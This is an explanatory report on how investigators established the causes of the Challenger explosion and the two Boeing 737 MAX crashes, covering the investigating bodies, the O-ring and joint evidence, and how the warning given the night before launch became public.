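# How investigators established the causes of the Challenger and Boeing 737 MAX disasters

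## The two disasters and the bodies that investigated them

NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven on 28 January 1986. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, investigators had good evidence within a month or so of what had failed. Finding out why experienced organisations had let the vehicles fly in that condition took much longer, and several bodies with quite different powers shared the work.

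### Challenger

At launch, a space shuttle consisted of a winged orbiter carrying the crew, a large disposable tank of liquid hydrogen and oxygen for the orbiter's engines, and two solid-fuel boosters attached to the sides of the tank. Challenger lifted off from Florida at 11:38 in the morning on the programme's 25th mission. Its crew included a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe. The air near the pad was 36°F (2°C), 15°F colder than at any earlier launch.

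Hot gas escaped through a joint low on the right-hand booster. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *Report to the President* (1986), a small flame at the joint grew into a plume, breached the tank and led to an almost explosive fire 73 seconds after liftoff. The orbiter then broke up, mainly from the force of the air rather than the fire. No alarm had sounded in the cockpit, and the crew could not have survived an abort while the boosters were still burning. NASA flew no shuttle for the next 32 months.

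Morton Thiokol built the boosters in segments in Utah, and workers stacked the segments at the launch site. The joints made there were called field joints. At each one, a steel tongue on the rim of the upper segment slid into a U-shaped slot on the rim of the lower one, and two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran round the joint to close the gap. When the motor lit, the pressure of the gas inside pushed the O-ring into the gap and helped to seal it. But the same pressure also bent the steel slightly and widened the gap, so the rubber had to spring outwards quickly enough to keep it filled. Cold rubber springs back slowly, and gas that gets past the ring before it has seated can burn the rubber away.

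### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified in 1967. The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a domestic flight from Jakarta, crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. An Indonesian diver died during the recovery work. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, bound from Addis Ababa to Nairobi, crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 on board. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives these figures and describes the circumstances of the two crashes as strikingly similar. Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide only after the second crash. The grounding lasted 20 months, according to the flight-tracking service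 Flightradar24.

Both crashes involved software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. Robert Sumwalt (2019), in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, testimony to a Senate committee, explained that Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up further at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and a vane on the side of the nose registered too high an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the vane still registered a high angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the tail again.

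MCAS depended on an accurate reading from the angle-of-attack vane. The flight recorders later showed that the left vane gave a falsely high reading on both accident flights. MCAS therefore pushed the nose down when the aircraft did not need it, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

### Who investigated Challenger

NASA began investigating first, with its own staff. President Ronald Reagan set up a commission by executive order on 3 February, six days after the accident. Its chairman was William Rogers, a former secretary of state and attorney general. The order gave the commission 120 days to establish the probable cause and recommend corrections. The heads of federal agencies had to supply the information it needed, as far as the law allowed. This requirement covered NASA but not private contractors such as Morton Thiokol, and the order itself did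 not give the commission power to subpoena witnesses. The order also made NASA responsible for the commission's funds, facilities and staff support.

The commission depended a good deal on the agency it was investigating. Its report described its members as "persons not connected with the mission", but they could still have ties to NASA. Sally Ride, who led one of its four panels, was a NASA astronaut. (Joseph Sutter, who led another, was a senior engineer at Boeing.) At first the members expected to oversee NASA's inquiry rather than run their own. That changed in the second week of February, when they learned in closed hearings that the joint had a troubled history and that Morton Thiokol had, the night before the flight, advised against launching. On 15 February Rogers announced that the decision process "may have been flawed" and asked NASA to keep anyone involved in it off the internal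 investigating teams. The commission later described this as the point at which its members became active investigators.

Even then NASA did most of the laboratory and wreckage work. More than 1,300 NASA employees and 3,100 contractor employees took part, while the commission's executive director started with 15 investigators. In March the commission brought in outside specialists in solid rockets to check the tests that NASA and Morton Thiokol were running on the company's own motor. The commission also interviewed more than 160 people and collected some 122,000 pages of documents, which let it compare what NASA's managers told it with what they had written at the time.

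Congress agreed to wait for the commission's findings. The House Committee on Science and Technology then held its own hearings and reported in October 1986. The committee could subpoena witnesses and also had authority over NASA's programme. The commission had deliberately limited its own review, and did not cover budgets or examine every part of the shuttle.

### Annex 13 and the investigations of the MAX

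The international rules for investigating civil air accidents shaped almost all of the first stage of the MAX inquiries, but they did not apply to Challenger, which was a government spacecraft. The rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, and are administered by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* sets out who may take part. The country where the accident happened leads the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and manufactured the aircraft may each send an accredited representative, with advisers. A country with a special interest, usually because its citizens died, may send an expert, who can visit the site and receive the facts that the lead country releases.

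Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, therefore led the Lion Air investigation, and Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau led the one into flight 302. The United States took part as the country of design and manufacture, represented by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot regulate. Its chairman, Sumwalt, told the Senate that NTSB staff saw all the evidence in both cases, and that Boeing, the FAA and the engine maker General Electric went with them to the crash sites as technical advisers. This arrangement puts the designer of the suspect system and the regulator that approved it inside the investigation. It's hard to see how investigators could do without them, since nobody else knew MCAS well enough to explain it, but it means investigators start out relying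 on interested parties.

The sole aim of an Annex 13 investigation is to prevent accidents. Under ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015), any proceedings to apportion blame or liability must be separate from it. This matters because a mechanic who expects his statement to be used in court has reason to say less. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) reviewed how aviation, railways and hospitals investigate accidents and found that safety teams usually keep what they collect away from disciplinary use so that staff will talk openly.

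This separation limits what a safety investigation can address, though. The KNKT's final report, released on 25 October 2019, listed nine contributing factors. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* recounts that one of them was the design of MCAS around a single sensor. An investigator working under Annex 13 can report that and recommend a change, but someone else has to determine whether anyone at Boeing knew better or misled the FAA about it.

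The country leading an investigation also controls what is published and when. Annex 13 calls for a preliminary report within 30 days and encourages a final one within a year. Indonesia issued its final report four days before the one-year target. Ethiopia's final report, the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), is dated 23 December 2022, more than three and a half years after the crash. The NTSB could address the US regulator without waiting for either country, and in September 2019 it sent the FAA seven recommendations on how manufacturers predict pilots' reactions to failures.

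### The American inquiries outside Annex 13

Four other bodies took up what the safety investigators could not, or would not normally, pursue.

The House Transportation Committee opened its investigation within days of the second crash and worked for 18 months. It held five hearings and about two dozen formal interviews, and Boeing, the FAA, several airlines and other parties gave it roughly 600,000 pages of records. Whistleblowers also contacted the committee directly. Its investigation produced the richest collection of internal documents on the MAX, and much of what outsiders know about decisions inside Boeing comes from it. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the committee's report, and its language is often accusatory, so the documents it reproduces are stronger evidence than the way it characterizes them.

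The inspector general is the internal auditor of the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA. His office, which had no reason to favour Boeing's lawyers or Boeing's critics, published a timeline of the MAX's certification in June 2020. It concluded in a later report, summarised in MIT Sloan's *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (2024), that weaknesses in how the FAA certified aircraft and delegated work had hindered the agency's oversight of the MAX.

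The FAA convened an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine the 737 MAX's certification. The panel's members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. It could read the files and recommend changes but could not punish anyone, and it reported to the FAA, whose work it was reviewing.

The Justice Department ran a criminal investigation and was the only one of these bodies that could bring charges. Prosecutors ask whether a person or company broke a particular law, which is a narrower question than what caused a crash. In a New Republic review of a book about Boeing, a former prosecutor from the unit that investigated wrote that the government was among those who had explained the disaster too neatly.

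### Three layers of cause

When these bodies seem to disagree about the cause of an accident, they are often describing different levels of cause. It helps to distinguish three levels.

| Layer | Challenger | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Physical failure | O-rings in a booster joint did not hold back the hot gas. | A false reading from one vane repeatedly set off MCAS. |
| Decision | Morton Thiokol's managers withdrew their engineers' advice against launching. | Boeing let MCAS act on the reading of a single vane. |
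| Systemic condition | NASA's management structure let safety problems bypass senior shuttle managers. | The FAA delegated much of the approval work to Boeing's own employees. |

Investigators can establish the physical cause from wreckage, film and recorders, often beyond serious dispute. To establish how a decision was made, they need testimony and documents from the time, and people tend to remember who said what in their own favour. A systemic cause is even harder to establish, because a standing arrangement such as delegation was also in place for all the aircraft that did not crash. Winfield and colleagues describe the model most investigators use for this, in which every safeguard, from the cockpit alarm to the regulator's rulebook, has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The model is useful, but investigators can easily name a dozen contributing conditions with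 it and still find it hard to tell which mattered most.

Where an inquiry stops also affects who looks responsible. The Republican congressman Sam Graves said that pilots trained in the United States could have handled both emergencies, which makes the pilots' response the decisive failure. The NTSB found that the pilots had not reacted as Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment, and concluded that the assumption needed fixing.

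Boeing and the FAA suggested that the MAX's certification had complied with regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure replied that two fatal crashes of a compliant aircraft in under five months showed that the regulatory system was broken. That is a fair answer to the compliance defence, but it doesn't identify which rule was at fault or show that a stricter regulator working under the same rules would have missed the problem.

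### Searchers and blockers

In this report, a searcher is a person or body whose work revealed a cause, and a blocker is a person, body, rule or incentive that kept one hidden. The same organisation can play both roles, sometimes in the same month.

For several days after the Challenger accident, NASA appeared to be withholding information from the public, according to the presidential commission, which thought the trauma of the loss might explain this. NASA began releasing a great deal of information once the commission pressed it, and its engineers later did much of the work that proved how the booster joint had failed.

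The Ethiopian bureau established what MCAS had done on flight 302 and gave a full account of the recorders and the wreckage. Under Annex 13, the lead country sends its draft to the other participants for comment. It should append any comments it does not accept, according to IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the international federation of pilots' associations. The NTSB (2022) complained that the final report left out its comments, and took the unusual step of publishing them itself. France's accident bureau also published separate comments. The current edition of Annex 13 requires an investigating authority to be independent of any body that could interfere with its objectivity. The Ethiopian bureau answers to the transport ministry, and the government owns Ethiopian Airlines. These ties are an obvious reason to worry, but they are not evidence that a minister or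 an airline manager asked anyone to leave anything out.

A rule can be a blocker with nobody wishing to hide anything. The lead country's control over information protects an investigation from leaks and premature theories, and it also lets a slow investigation keep everyone else waiting. (There is a partial remedy: if the lead country publishes neither a final report nor an interim statement promptly, another participant can ask to release the safety issues itself, and may go ahead if it hears nothing for 30 days.)

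Calling someone a blocker therefore describes the effect of their actions. Showing that they meant to conceal a cause also requires evidence of what they knew at the time and what they were trying to achieve by keeping quiet.

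## How the physical cause of the Challenger accident was proved

Launch films showed a flame low on the right-hand booster about 14 seconds before Challenger broke up, but they did not settle which part had failed first. A leaking booster could have burned through the hydrogen tank beside it, or a leaking tank could have fed a fire that burned through the booster. Investigators had to rule out the rest of the vehicle and find exactly where the gas had escaped before they could ask why. Their evidence for the location is very strong, while their explanation of why the joint there leaked that morning is good but incomplete.

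### Ruling out the rest of the vehicle

A separate working group for each major part of the shuttle listed the faults in that part that could have destroyed the vehicle, according to the report of NASA's Accident Analysis Team (NASA, 1986). The groups checked each fault against film, manufacturing records, wreckage and telemetry (measurements radioed to the ground during flight). The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reviewed this work, also examined the possibility of sabotage in closed session and found no evidence of it.

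Investigators easily ruled out the orbiter's structure and its main payload as causes. Salvage crews recovered about 30 per cent of the orbiter, and apart from the engines, its broken surfaces showed that the structure had been overloaded, with no internal burning or blast damage. The main payload was a communications satellite, which sent its data through a cable in the rocket stage beneath it. The data would have stopped if the satellite had broken loose in the cargo bay, but they continued until the vehicle broke up.

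The external tank was the most serious alternative to the booster as the cause of the accident, because its hydrogen fed the final fire. Crews recovered only about a fifth of the tank, so investigators also needed other evidence. An inspection team had checked the vehicle 20 minutes before launch and seen none of the vapour or frost that escaping liquid hydrogen would produce. Tests showed that a leak of even a few hundredths of a pound a second would have been visible. A leak at liftoff would also have caught fire when the engines or boosters lit, and the fire would have spread to foam insulation on the ring that attached the booster to the tank. Burning foam gives off thick black smoke and open flame, and the cameras recorded no smoke or flame on that scale. Investigators also re-examined the X-rays of the tank and found one flaw that earlier inspectors had missed, a 0.4-inch imperfection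 in a weld. Salvage crews had recovered that piece, and the flaw had not grown.

All three main engines had burned inside, so investigators needed a different argument to rule them out as the cause. On 23 February, crews raised the engines, still attached to their mounting structure, from about 85 feet of water. Technicians removed the memory units from two of the engines' control computers, flushed them with purified water, dried and baked them, and read the data. The first abnormal engine reading was a fall in fuel pressure at 72.564 seconds, long after the flame had appeared on the booster. As the hydrogen supply failed, the mixture became too rich in oxygen, the turbines overheated and the computers began shutting the engines down. The burns inside the engines matched that sequence, which showed that the tank's failure had caused the engine damage.

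That left the boosters as possible causes. Each carried explosive charges so that a safety officer could destroy it if it went off course. Those charges could not have gone off at 73 seconds, when the shuttle broke up, because cameras filmed both boosters flying on until the officer fired the charges at 110 seconds. Investigators ruled out the left booster, and then every part of the right one except its motor.

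Cracked propellant in the right motor looked possible for a while. Soon after liftoff, the pressure in that motor was 22 pounds per square inch higher than in the left, about what a large crack would produce. A crack of that size would have kept the pressure high for about a minute, but it stayed high for no more than 24 seconds. A hole in the motor's half-inch steel wall was also unlikely. Engineers calculated that any hole wider than an inch would have torn the whole case open within milliseconds, and the films showed no such rupture. If the wall had failed, the smoke at ignition would also have been a coincidence.

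### Where the gas escaped

Each booster had three field joints. The evidence pointed to the lowest one on the right-hand booster, called the aft field joint. Investigators gave positions around its circumference in degrees.

At 0.678 seconds after the ignition command, a puff of smoke appeared just above this joint. The cameras with the best view had malfunctioned, so analysts used film from others and could place the source only within a fairly wide arc. More puffs followed, roughly three a second, until about 2.5 seconds after the command. The boosters naturally flex at about the same rate just after release from the pad, which suggests gas was escaping each time the joint flexed open.

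A flame appeared in the same area at 58.788 seconds. Telemetry, which did not depend on cameras, showed the pressure in the right motor beginning to fall below the pressure in the left at about 60 seconds. This confirmed that the right motor was leaking gas, but could not show where. At about the same time, the plume bent where it struck the external tank. It changed shape abruptly at 64.66 seconds, when hydrogen began to escape, and about two seconds later telemetry showed that the tank was having trouble maintaining its pressure. At 72.2 seconds, motion sensors showed the right booster moving differently from the rest of the vehicle because its lower attachment to the tank had given way. The bottom of the tank began to fail less than a second later.

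The wreckage lay in 100 to 1,200 feet of water at the edge of the Gulf Stream. Searchers used a remotely controlled submarine with a television camera and relayed its pictures to engineers who knew the boosters well enough to judge which pieces were worth raising. Two of the pieces, numbered 131 and 712, came from opposite sides of the suspect joint. Each had part of a large burned hole in it.

| Evidence | What it showed | Position around the joint |
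|---|---|---|
| Film from 0.678 seconds | Puffs of smoke | 270–315° |
| Film from 58.788 seconds | A flame growing into a plume | About 305° |
| Piece 131, from above the joint | A hole about 27 inches wide | 296–318° |
| Piece 712, from below the joint | A burned edge about 33 inches long | Roughly 291–320° |

This agreement is the best evidence in the investigation, because analysts had already made the joint their main suspect from the films, and the recovered metal could have proved them wrong. The pieces also showed that hot gas had flowed outwards from the motor, because it had worn the inside edges of the hole in piece 131 to a slope. Grooves on either side of the hole began where the O-rings had been, which meant that the rings were still sealing the rest of the joint late in the flight and that the failure had started in one place.

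The sequence still had gaps. No leak was visible between about 3 and 58 seconds into the flight. The commission suggested that either a small leak continued out of sight or aluminium oxide and other debris from the burning propellant plugged the hole for a time. In either case, wind gusts and the steering to correct for them could have made the leak worse. The steering system worked harder than on any earlier flight, although the loads on the vehicle stayed within its design limits. Crews never found the strut that had held the lower end of the booster to the tank, so investigators could not say exactly where that attachment broke.

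### Cold rubber in a widening gap

NASA's working group on the booster motor began with 22 possible failures, seven of which involved a leak of hot gas, and then tried to rule them out.

Investigators suspected early on that an O-ring might have been faulty. A photograph taken during assembly seemed to show an irregular dark line beside the second O-ring in the failed joint, and specialists who measured a print of it thought the line might be a defect. The working group then obtained the original negative, and its sharper image showed that the line was the shadow of a ridge of grease. Technicians made similar ridges by greasing a test piece in the usual way. The group also remeasured about 190 O-rings still in storage. Eight failed the inspection, but the worst was only 0.003 inch too thin.

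Investigators could not rule out four explanations for the joint's failure: damage or debris from assembly, ice in the joint, O-rings slowed by the cold, and putty that had kept gas from reaching the O-rings in time.

At ignition, the gap widened by about 0.029 inch at the first O-ring and 0.017 inch at the second, with almost all of the movement occurring within 600 milliseconds. To test the effect of cold, engineers then squeezed pieces of O-ring by 0.040 inch for two hours, released them and timed their recovery at temperatures from 10°F to 75°F. An O-ring at 75°F was five times as responsive as one at 30°F. At 25°F, an O-ring could follow only about 0.005 inch of the widening gap during ignition.

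A slow O-ring could still seal if gas got behind it and pushed it across the gap, but this was harder in a tight joint than in a loose one. If the gap before ignition was only 0.004 inch (0.1 mm), the metal squeezed the O-ring against all three walls of its groove, leaving no room for gas to get behind it. A warm O-ring would spring back from the walls as the joint opened, but a cold one stayed flattened while the gas went past.

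Morton Thiokol and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the booster programme, each built a small-scale rig to test whether the O-rings would seal in the cold. The rigs reproduced the pressure in the motor and the speed at which the gap opened. With a starting gap of 0.020 inch, the O-rings sealed in most tests at 25°F. With 0.010 inch they also sealed at 25°F, but a little gas got past first. With 0.004 inch they failed at 25°F, were unreliable at 40°F and 50°F, and sealed consistently, with no gas getting past, only when the temperature reached 55°F (13°C).

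Conditions at Challenger's failed joint were probably close to the worst of these. Investigators used factory measurements to calculate an average gap of 0.004 inch. They estimated the temperature at the 300-degree position at 28°F (−2°C), give or take 5°F. The opposite side of the booster, which faced the sun, was at about 50°F.

### Putty, ice and out-of-round segments

A layer of insulating putty was supposed to keep hot gas from reaching the O-rings directly. In Morton Thiokol's design, the commission explained, the O-rings took most of the pressure, and the putty was the only other barrier. Engineers expected the pressure to push the putty outwards like a piston. The air trapped ahead of it would then press the first O-ring into place.

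Before the accident, nobody had properly considered that the putty might hold back the pressure for too long. In one test, engineers left putty in humid air for ten hours and then applied pressure at 75°F. The pressure took 530 milliseconds to reach the O-ring, by which time the gap would have been almost fully open. Similar putty at 20°F delayed the pressure by 1.9 seconds. On another rig, set to Challenger's estimated temperature and gap, the O-ring did not seal when the putty held back the pressure for 250 to 500 milliseconds. If gas blew a hole through the putty instead of being held back, the pressure reached the O-ring promptly, but the gas arrived as a hot jet that could burn the rubber.

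Evidence that ice may have formed in the booster joints came from launch-site workers. After the accident, they reported that water had run out of the joints from an earlier mission, STS-9, when they took them apart. They had not mentioned it before, perhaps because they had not thought it important, and no one had recorded it. Challenger had been exposed to about seven inches of rain during its 38 days on the pad, more than STS-9 had been, and the overnight low before launch was 24°F.

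Freezing water could push the second O-ring out of position. Morton Thiokol engineers tested the effect at 25°F, in conditions where the O-ring sealed without ice. They removed the first O-ring so that only the second could hold the gas, then froze water behind it. The second O-ring failed to seal. Ice could therefore have disabled the backup, but it was unlikely to have reached the first O-ring, so it could not explain the whole leak. The vehicle's position at launch was also slight evidence against ice, because it was leaning about a quarter of a degree in a direction that would have drawn water away from the part of the joint that failed.

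Assembly and reuse affected the fit. The heavy segments travelled by rail on their sides and arrived slightly oval. Workers had unusual trouble fitting together the two that met at this joint. They lifted the upper one repeatedly to let its weight reshape it, and finally squeezed it with a special tool. The fit was tightest at about 120 and 300 degrees, and the 300-degree position was inside the area that later burned through. However, the segments could have relaxed into a different shape in the seven weeks between assembly and launch.

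NASA also sent two used segments back to the company that had machined them. After four and five uses, the diameters of their sealing surfaces had grown by 0.022 to 0.034 inch, and the outer surface of the gap had grown less than the inner one. If Challenger's segments had changed at the same rate, the gap in the failed joint could have closed completely.

When engineers forced a one-foot section of joint together slightly out of line, the edges shaved off slivers of metal. Simulated slivers up to 0.003 inch thick could lie against an O-ring without the standard leak check detecting them. The commission wrote that tests of whether such debris could break a seal were unfinished and that it could not rule out the possibility. Later in the same chapter, in its list of findings, it dismissed debris as a factor in the accident. The earlier statement seems to fit the evidence better.

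### Why only one joint failed

The rigs showed what could go wrong, but they did not fully reproduce conditions in a real booster. They squeezed the O-ring evenly, whereas a real joint was tighter in some places than in others. Gas entering through a loose section might have helped to seat the O-ring elsewhere. The tests also left out the forces from the struts and the air. The 55°F result therefore applies to a particular gap in a laboratory fixture and does not establish a safe launch temperature for Challenger.

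It is harder to explain why the other five field joints did not visibly leak. All six were cold, several had a similarly tight fit, and the joints nearer the top of the boosters opened about 0.008 inch further under pressure than the one that failed. Investigators did not know whether the other five had been damaged.

The failed joint was difficult to assemble, and it was next to a strut that made the gap open 10 to 20 per cent more in the area where the gas escaped. The NASA working group suggested that the erratic behaviour of the putty had been the deciding factor. That is plausible, but the tests showed only that putty varied a great deal, and could not show what the putty in this joint had done on the morning of the launch.

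Nobody could say how much the cold, the putty, the ice, the reuse of the segments and their shape had each contributed. Some of these factors interacted. Cold made the rubber seals respond more slowly, lengthened the delay caused by the putty and froze any water in the joint, and a tight fit mattered much more when the rubber was cold.

### Was it the cold or the design?

In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, Charles Camarda (2026) argued that the accident was caused by "a deviant joint design which opened instead of closed when loaded". Camarda is a former NASA astronaut and heat-shield specialist who flew on the first shuttle mission after the loss of Columbia, according to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*. He argued that neither the O-rings nor the temperature had caused the accident, contrary to the popular explanation that a cold O-ring failed, which the physicist Richard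 Feynman made famous with a demonstration using iced water. As evidence, Camarda pointed out that NASA later changed the structure of the joint but kept the same O-rings. He also argued that launching only in warm weather would not have been an adequate remedy.

Camarda discussed Challenger while opposing NASA's decision to fly a crew around the Moon on Artemis II with a heat shield he considered defective. He thought the agency was again relying on calculations that left out how the hardware actually failed. His example from Challenger was an earlier model of O-ring damage that did not include the opening of the joint. His case against the Artemis II flight gave him a reason to stress design over weather, but that doesn't make his engineering argument wrong.

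The commission's conclusion was closer to Camarda's than to the popular one. It blamed the failure of the seal on "a faulty design unacceptably sensitive to a number of factors". It listed temperature first, followed by the dimensions of the parts, the materials, reuse, processing and the way the joint reacted to changing loads. The commission also reproduced a 1977 briefing chart in which Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, said that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable because the joint could move and open the gap.

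A lesser-known NASA test strongly supports Camarda. In a fixture whose gap did not open, compressed O-rings sealed at temperatures as low as −10°F, far colder than on the day of the launch. Cold rubber was dangerous in the shuttle's joint because the joint moved away from it. O-ring damage on earlier flights was more common in cold weather but had also occurred at 75°F.

But Camarda went too far in denying that the temperature was a cause at all. In tests with the same moving joint and the same 0.004-inch gap, the O-rings failed at 25°F and sealed at 55°F. The design had also flown on the 24 earlier missions, so it can't explain by itself why Challenger was lost on this one. The cold that morning helps to explain the timing, because the design left the vehicle vulnerable to cold. NASA's accident team recommended changing the joint so that it would seal under all the factors the team had tested,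 alone or in combination.

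## How the warning given the night before launch became public

About 30 people took part in the teleconference of 27 January 1986, in which Morton Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. A few others knew before liftoff. Bob Ebeling, one of the engineers, told his daughter on the drive to work that the shuttle would blow up, she recalled in Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026). Roger Boisjoly, who led the effort to stop the launch, had told his wife the night before, according to his unpublished memoir, which The Philadelphia Inquirer's *40 years later, a new look at lessons from the Challenger disaster* draws on. But the presidential commission did not learn of the advice until 10 February, and the public had no detailed account of it until 20 February.

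| Date in 1986 | What came out | Who learned it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | A NASA budget analyst had warned about the O-rings in July 1985. | The public |
| 10 February | Morton Thiokol had at first advised against launching. | The commission, in closed session |
| 14 February | The engineers had not changed their minds when their managers did. | The commission, in closed session |
| 15 February | The launch decision "may have been flawed". | The public |
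| 20 February | What the two sides had said to each other on the call. | The public, through NPR |
| 25–27 February | Sworn testimony from Morton Thiokol and NASA. | The public |

### NASA's first account

Nobody taped the call the night before launch, and Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that his centre did not normally record such calls. The only accounts of what was said therefore came from the participants' memories and notes. All the participants worked for NASA or Morton Thiokol, and the company had ordered its engineers not to talk publicly about the accident.

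The commission could have learned of the warning at its first public hearing, on 6 February. Judson Lovingood, a shuttle manager at Marshall who had been on the call, mentioned some concern about the cold and then testified that "Thiokol recommended to proceed in the launch". According to Michigan Public, he left out the company's earlier recommendation against launching, and the commissioners moved on. The omission was hard to notice because what he said about the outcome was true.

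The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, already knew that the O-rings had been a problem. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had briefed him at his request on 4 February, and the second line of his notes mentions scorched O-rings. Feynman (1987) recalled in a lecture that NASA's officials told the commission only a small fraction of what he had learned when they testified two days later. He wanted to start questioning engineers at once, but William Rogers, the chairman, wanted to wait for a visit to the Kennedy Space Center the following week. Rogers at first opposed even a private briefing at NASA headquarters, but he gave way, and on Saturday 8 February a NASA official, Michael Weeks, took Feynman through the history of damaged seals, flight by flight.

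### Richard Cook's memo

On Sunday 9 February the New York Times reported that NASA had been warned the booster posed a risk of disaster. The newspaper had obtained six internal documents, of which a memo dated 23 July 1985 drew the most attention. Its author, Richard Cook, was a budget analyst who had joined NASA only that month. Engineers had told him that the seals were a potentially major problem for safety and cost, and he advised his superior to allow for a repair in the next budget.

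William Graham, NASA's acting head, had heard about the story on Saturday afternoon and telephoned Rogers. They agreed to hold a closed meeting on Monday and a public one on Tuesday. The transcript of Monday's meeting, published by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, is the best evidence of how the commission and NASA dealt with each other at this stage. Rogers told the NASA managers that the inquiry was "not in any way adversarial". He also said he would have expected them to be eager to produce this material the previous week, and asked them to volunteer information in future. Jesse Moore, the head of the shuttle programme, replied that his staff had already been collecting the material for the visit to Kennedy.

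Weeks tried to play down Cook's memo. He called Cook a financial person who had been "picking up things in a hallway", and recommended a more careful memo by Irving Davids, a senior engineer, which he described as a response to Cook's. Rogers pointed out that Davids's memo, dated 17 July, came before Cook's, dated 23 July. Rogers and another commissioner, the journalist Robert Hotz, then kept asking whether Cook's memo was accurate, until Weeks conceded that it was "substantially accurate".

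Moore said that nobody in his technical office had seen Cook's memo before the press did. If so, it stayed hidden without anyone needing to suppress it, because one budget analyst had sent it to another. That does not explain NASA's silence about the seals. Davids had written his memo to tell top managers about the damage, and NASA's own budget papers listed the O-rings as a "budget threat". Rogers thought the phrase would look terrible in public. Feynman defended it because people who warn that a repair may cost money have at least accepted that they may need to make one.

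Cook's memo showed that people at NASA had known about a dangerous fault for months. It didn't mention the cold or the night before the launch, but it forced the commission to hold the meeting where that subject came up.

### Allan McDonald speaks

Late on Monday afternoon the astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the commission, asked whether NASA had any internal correspondence about how the O-rings would work. Moore passed the question to Mulloy as one about low temperatures, and Mulloy mentioned some test results. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, then reminded Mulloy that he had discussed the matter with Morton Thiokol shortly before the launch.

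Mulloy said that during the teleconference Morton Thiokol had pointed out that the launch would be colder than any before it, and that everyone had then concluded "there was no problem with the predicted temperatures". After this account, the conversation moved on to ice on the launch pad, leak tests and cracked propellant. Later, Mulloy told Rogers that Allan McDonald wanted to make a point.

McDonald directed Morton Thiokol's booster motor project and had been at Kennedy for the call. He told the commission that the company's recommendation had been "not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit", the temperature of the O-rings on the coldest previous flight. Its engineers expected the O-rings to be at 26 to 29°F for this launch. NASA found the recommendation unacceptable and asked the company to reassess it. The company's people in Utah left the call for about half an hour and came back recommending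 a launch.

Later accounts are more dramatic than the transcript. In an interview 30 years afterwards, McDonald remembered being unable to keep quiet after hearing Mulloy, and Rogers asking him to come down to the floor and repeat himself. In the transcript, Mulloy introduces him and Rogers asks him to stand up again and speak louder. Feynman remembered McDonald coming to the meeting on his own, but Moore had introduced him at the start as one of four Morton Thiokol employees in Moore's group. The substance of what McDonald said is the same in every version. In the transcript, though, Lucas, one of NASA's most senior managers in the room, is the first to mention the discussion with Morton Thiokol, so he deserves some of the credit for revealing it.

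McDonald's disclosure was also incomplete. When Rogers asked whether he had never changed his mind, he answered, "We did change our mind afterwards," meaning the company. He had been in Florida and could not say what had happened in Utah during the break, so the commission still did not know that the engineers there had kept objecting.

Rogers understood at once that people would scrutinise the matter for years. But he treated McDonald's account of the decision in Utah as hearsay and said he wanted to question the people who had made that decision. He told McDonald the Morton Thiokol witnesses would not be needed the next day.

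That was a defensible way to question witnesses, but Rogers spent much of the rest of the meeting helping NASA prepare for the public hearing, which is harder to defend. Speaking of how the managers had handled the seal problem, he told them, "At least we have to show that it wasn't done in a careless fashion." He could not yet know whether that was true. In the same conversation, he urged Moore to release all the documents, including those the New York Times did not have.

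### The ice water

At the public hearing on Tuesday 11 February, Rogers announced that NASA had "complied fully" with the commission's request for documents and had been very forthcoming, and he asked everyone to keep to the subject of the seals. He said the commission would take up the weather later, in closed meetings, with witnesses from Morton Thiokol, according to the commission's transcript. Cook testified that day, but the commission did not tell the public what it had learned from McDonald the afternoon before.

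Feynman, too, wanted to do some of the work in private. He warned that the first explanation of an accident often turns out to be flawed, and he didn't want newspapers reporting each theory as a conclusion. Later in the hearing he gave the inquiry's most famous demonstration, using ice water to show that the rubber in the O-rings was slow to spring back when cold.

The idea had come from Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general who also sat on the commission. Feynman recalled that Kutyna telephoned on Sunday 9 February, said he had been working on his carburettor, and asked what cold would do to the rubber seals. Feynman answered that they would stiffen and lose their resilience. He always credited Kutyna with the clue.

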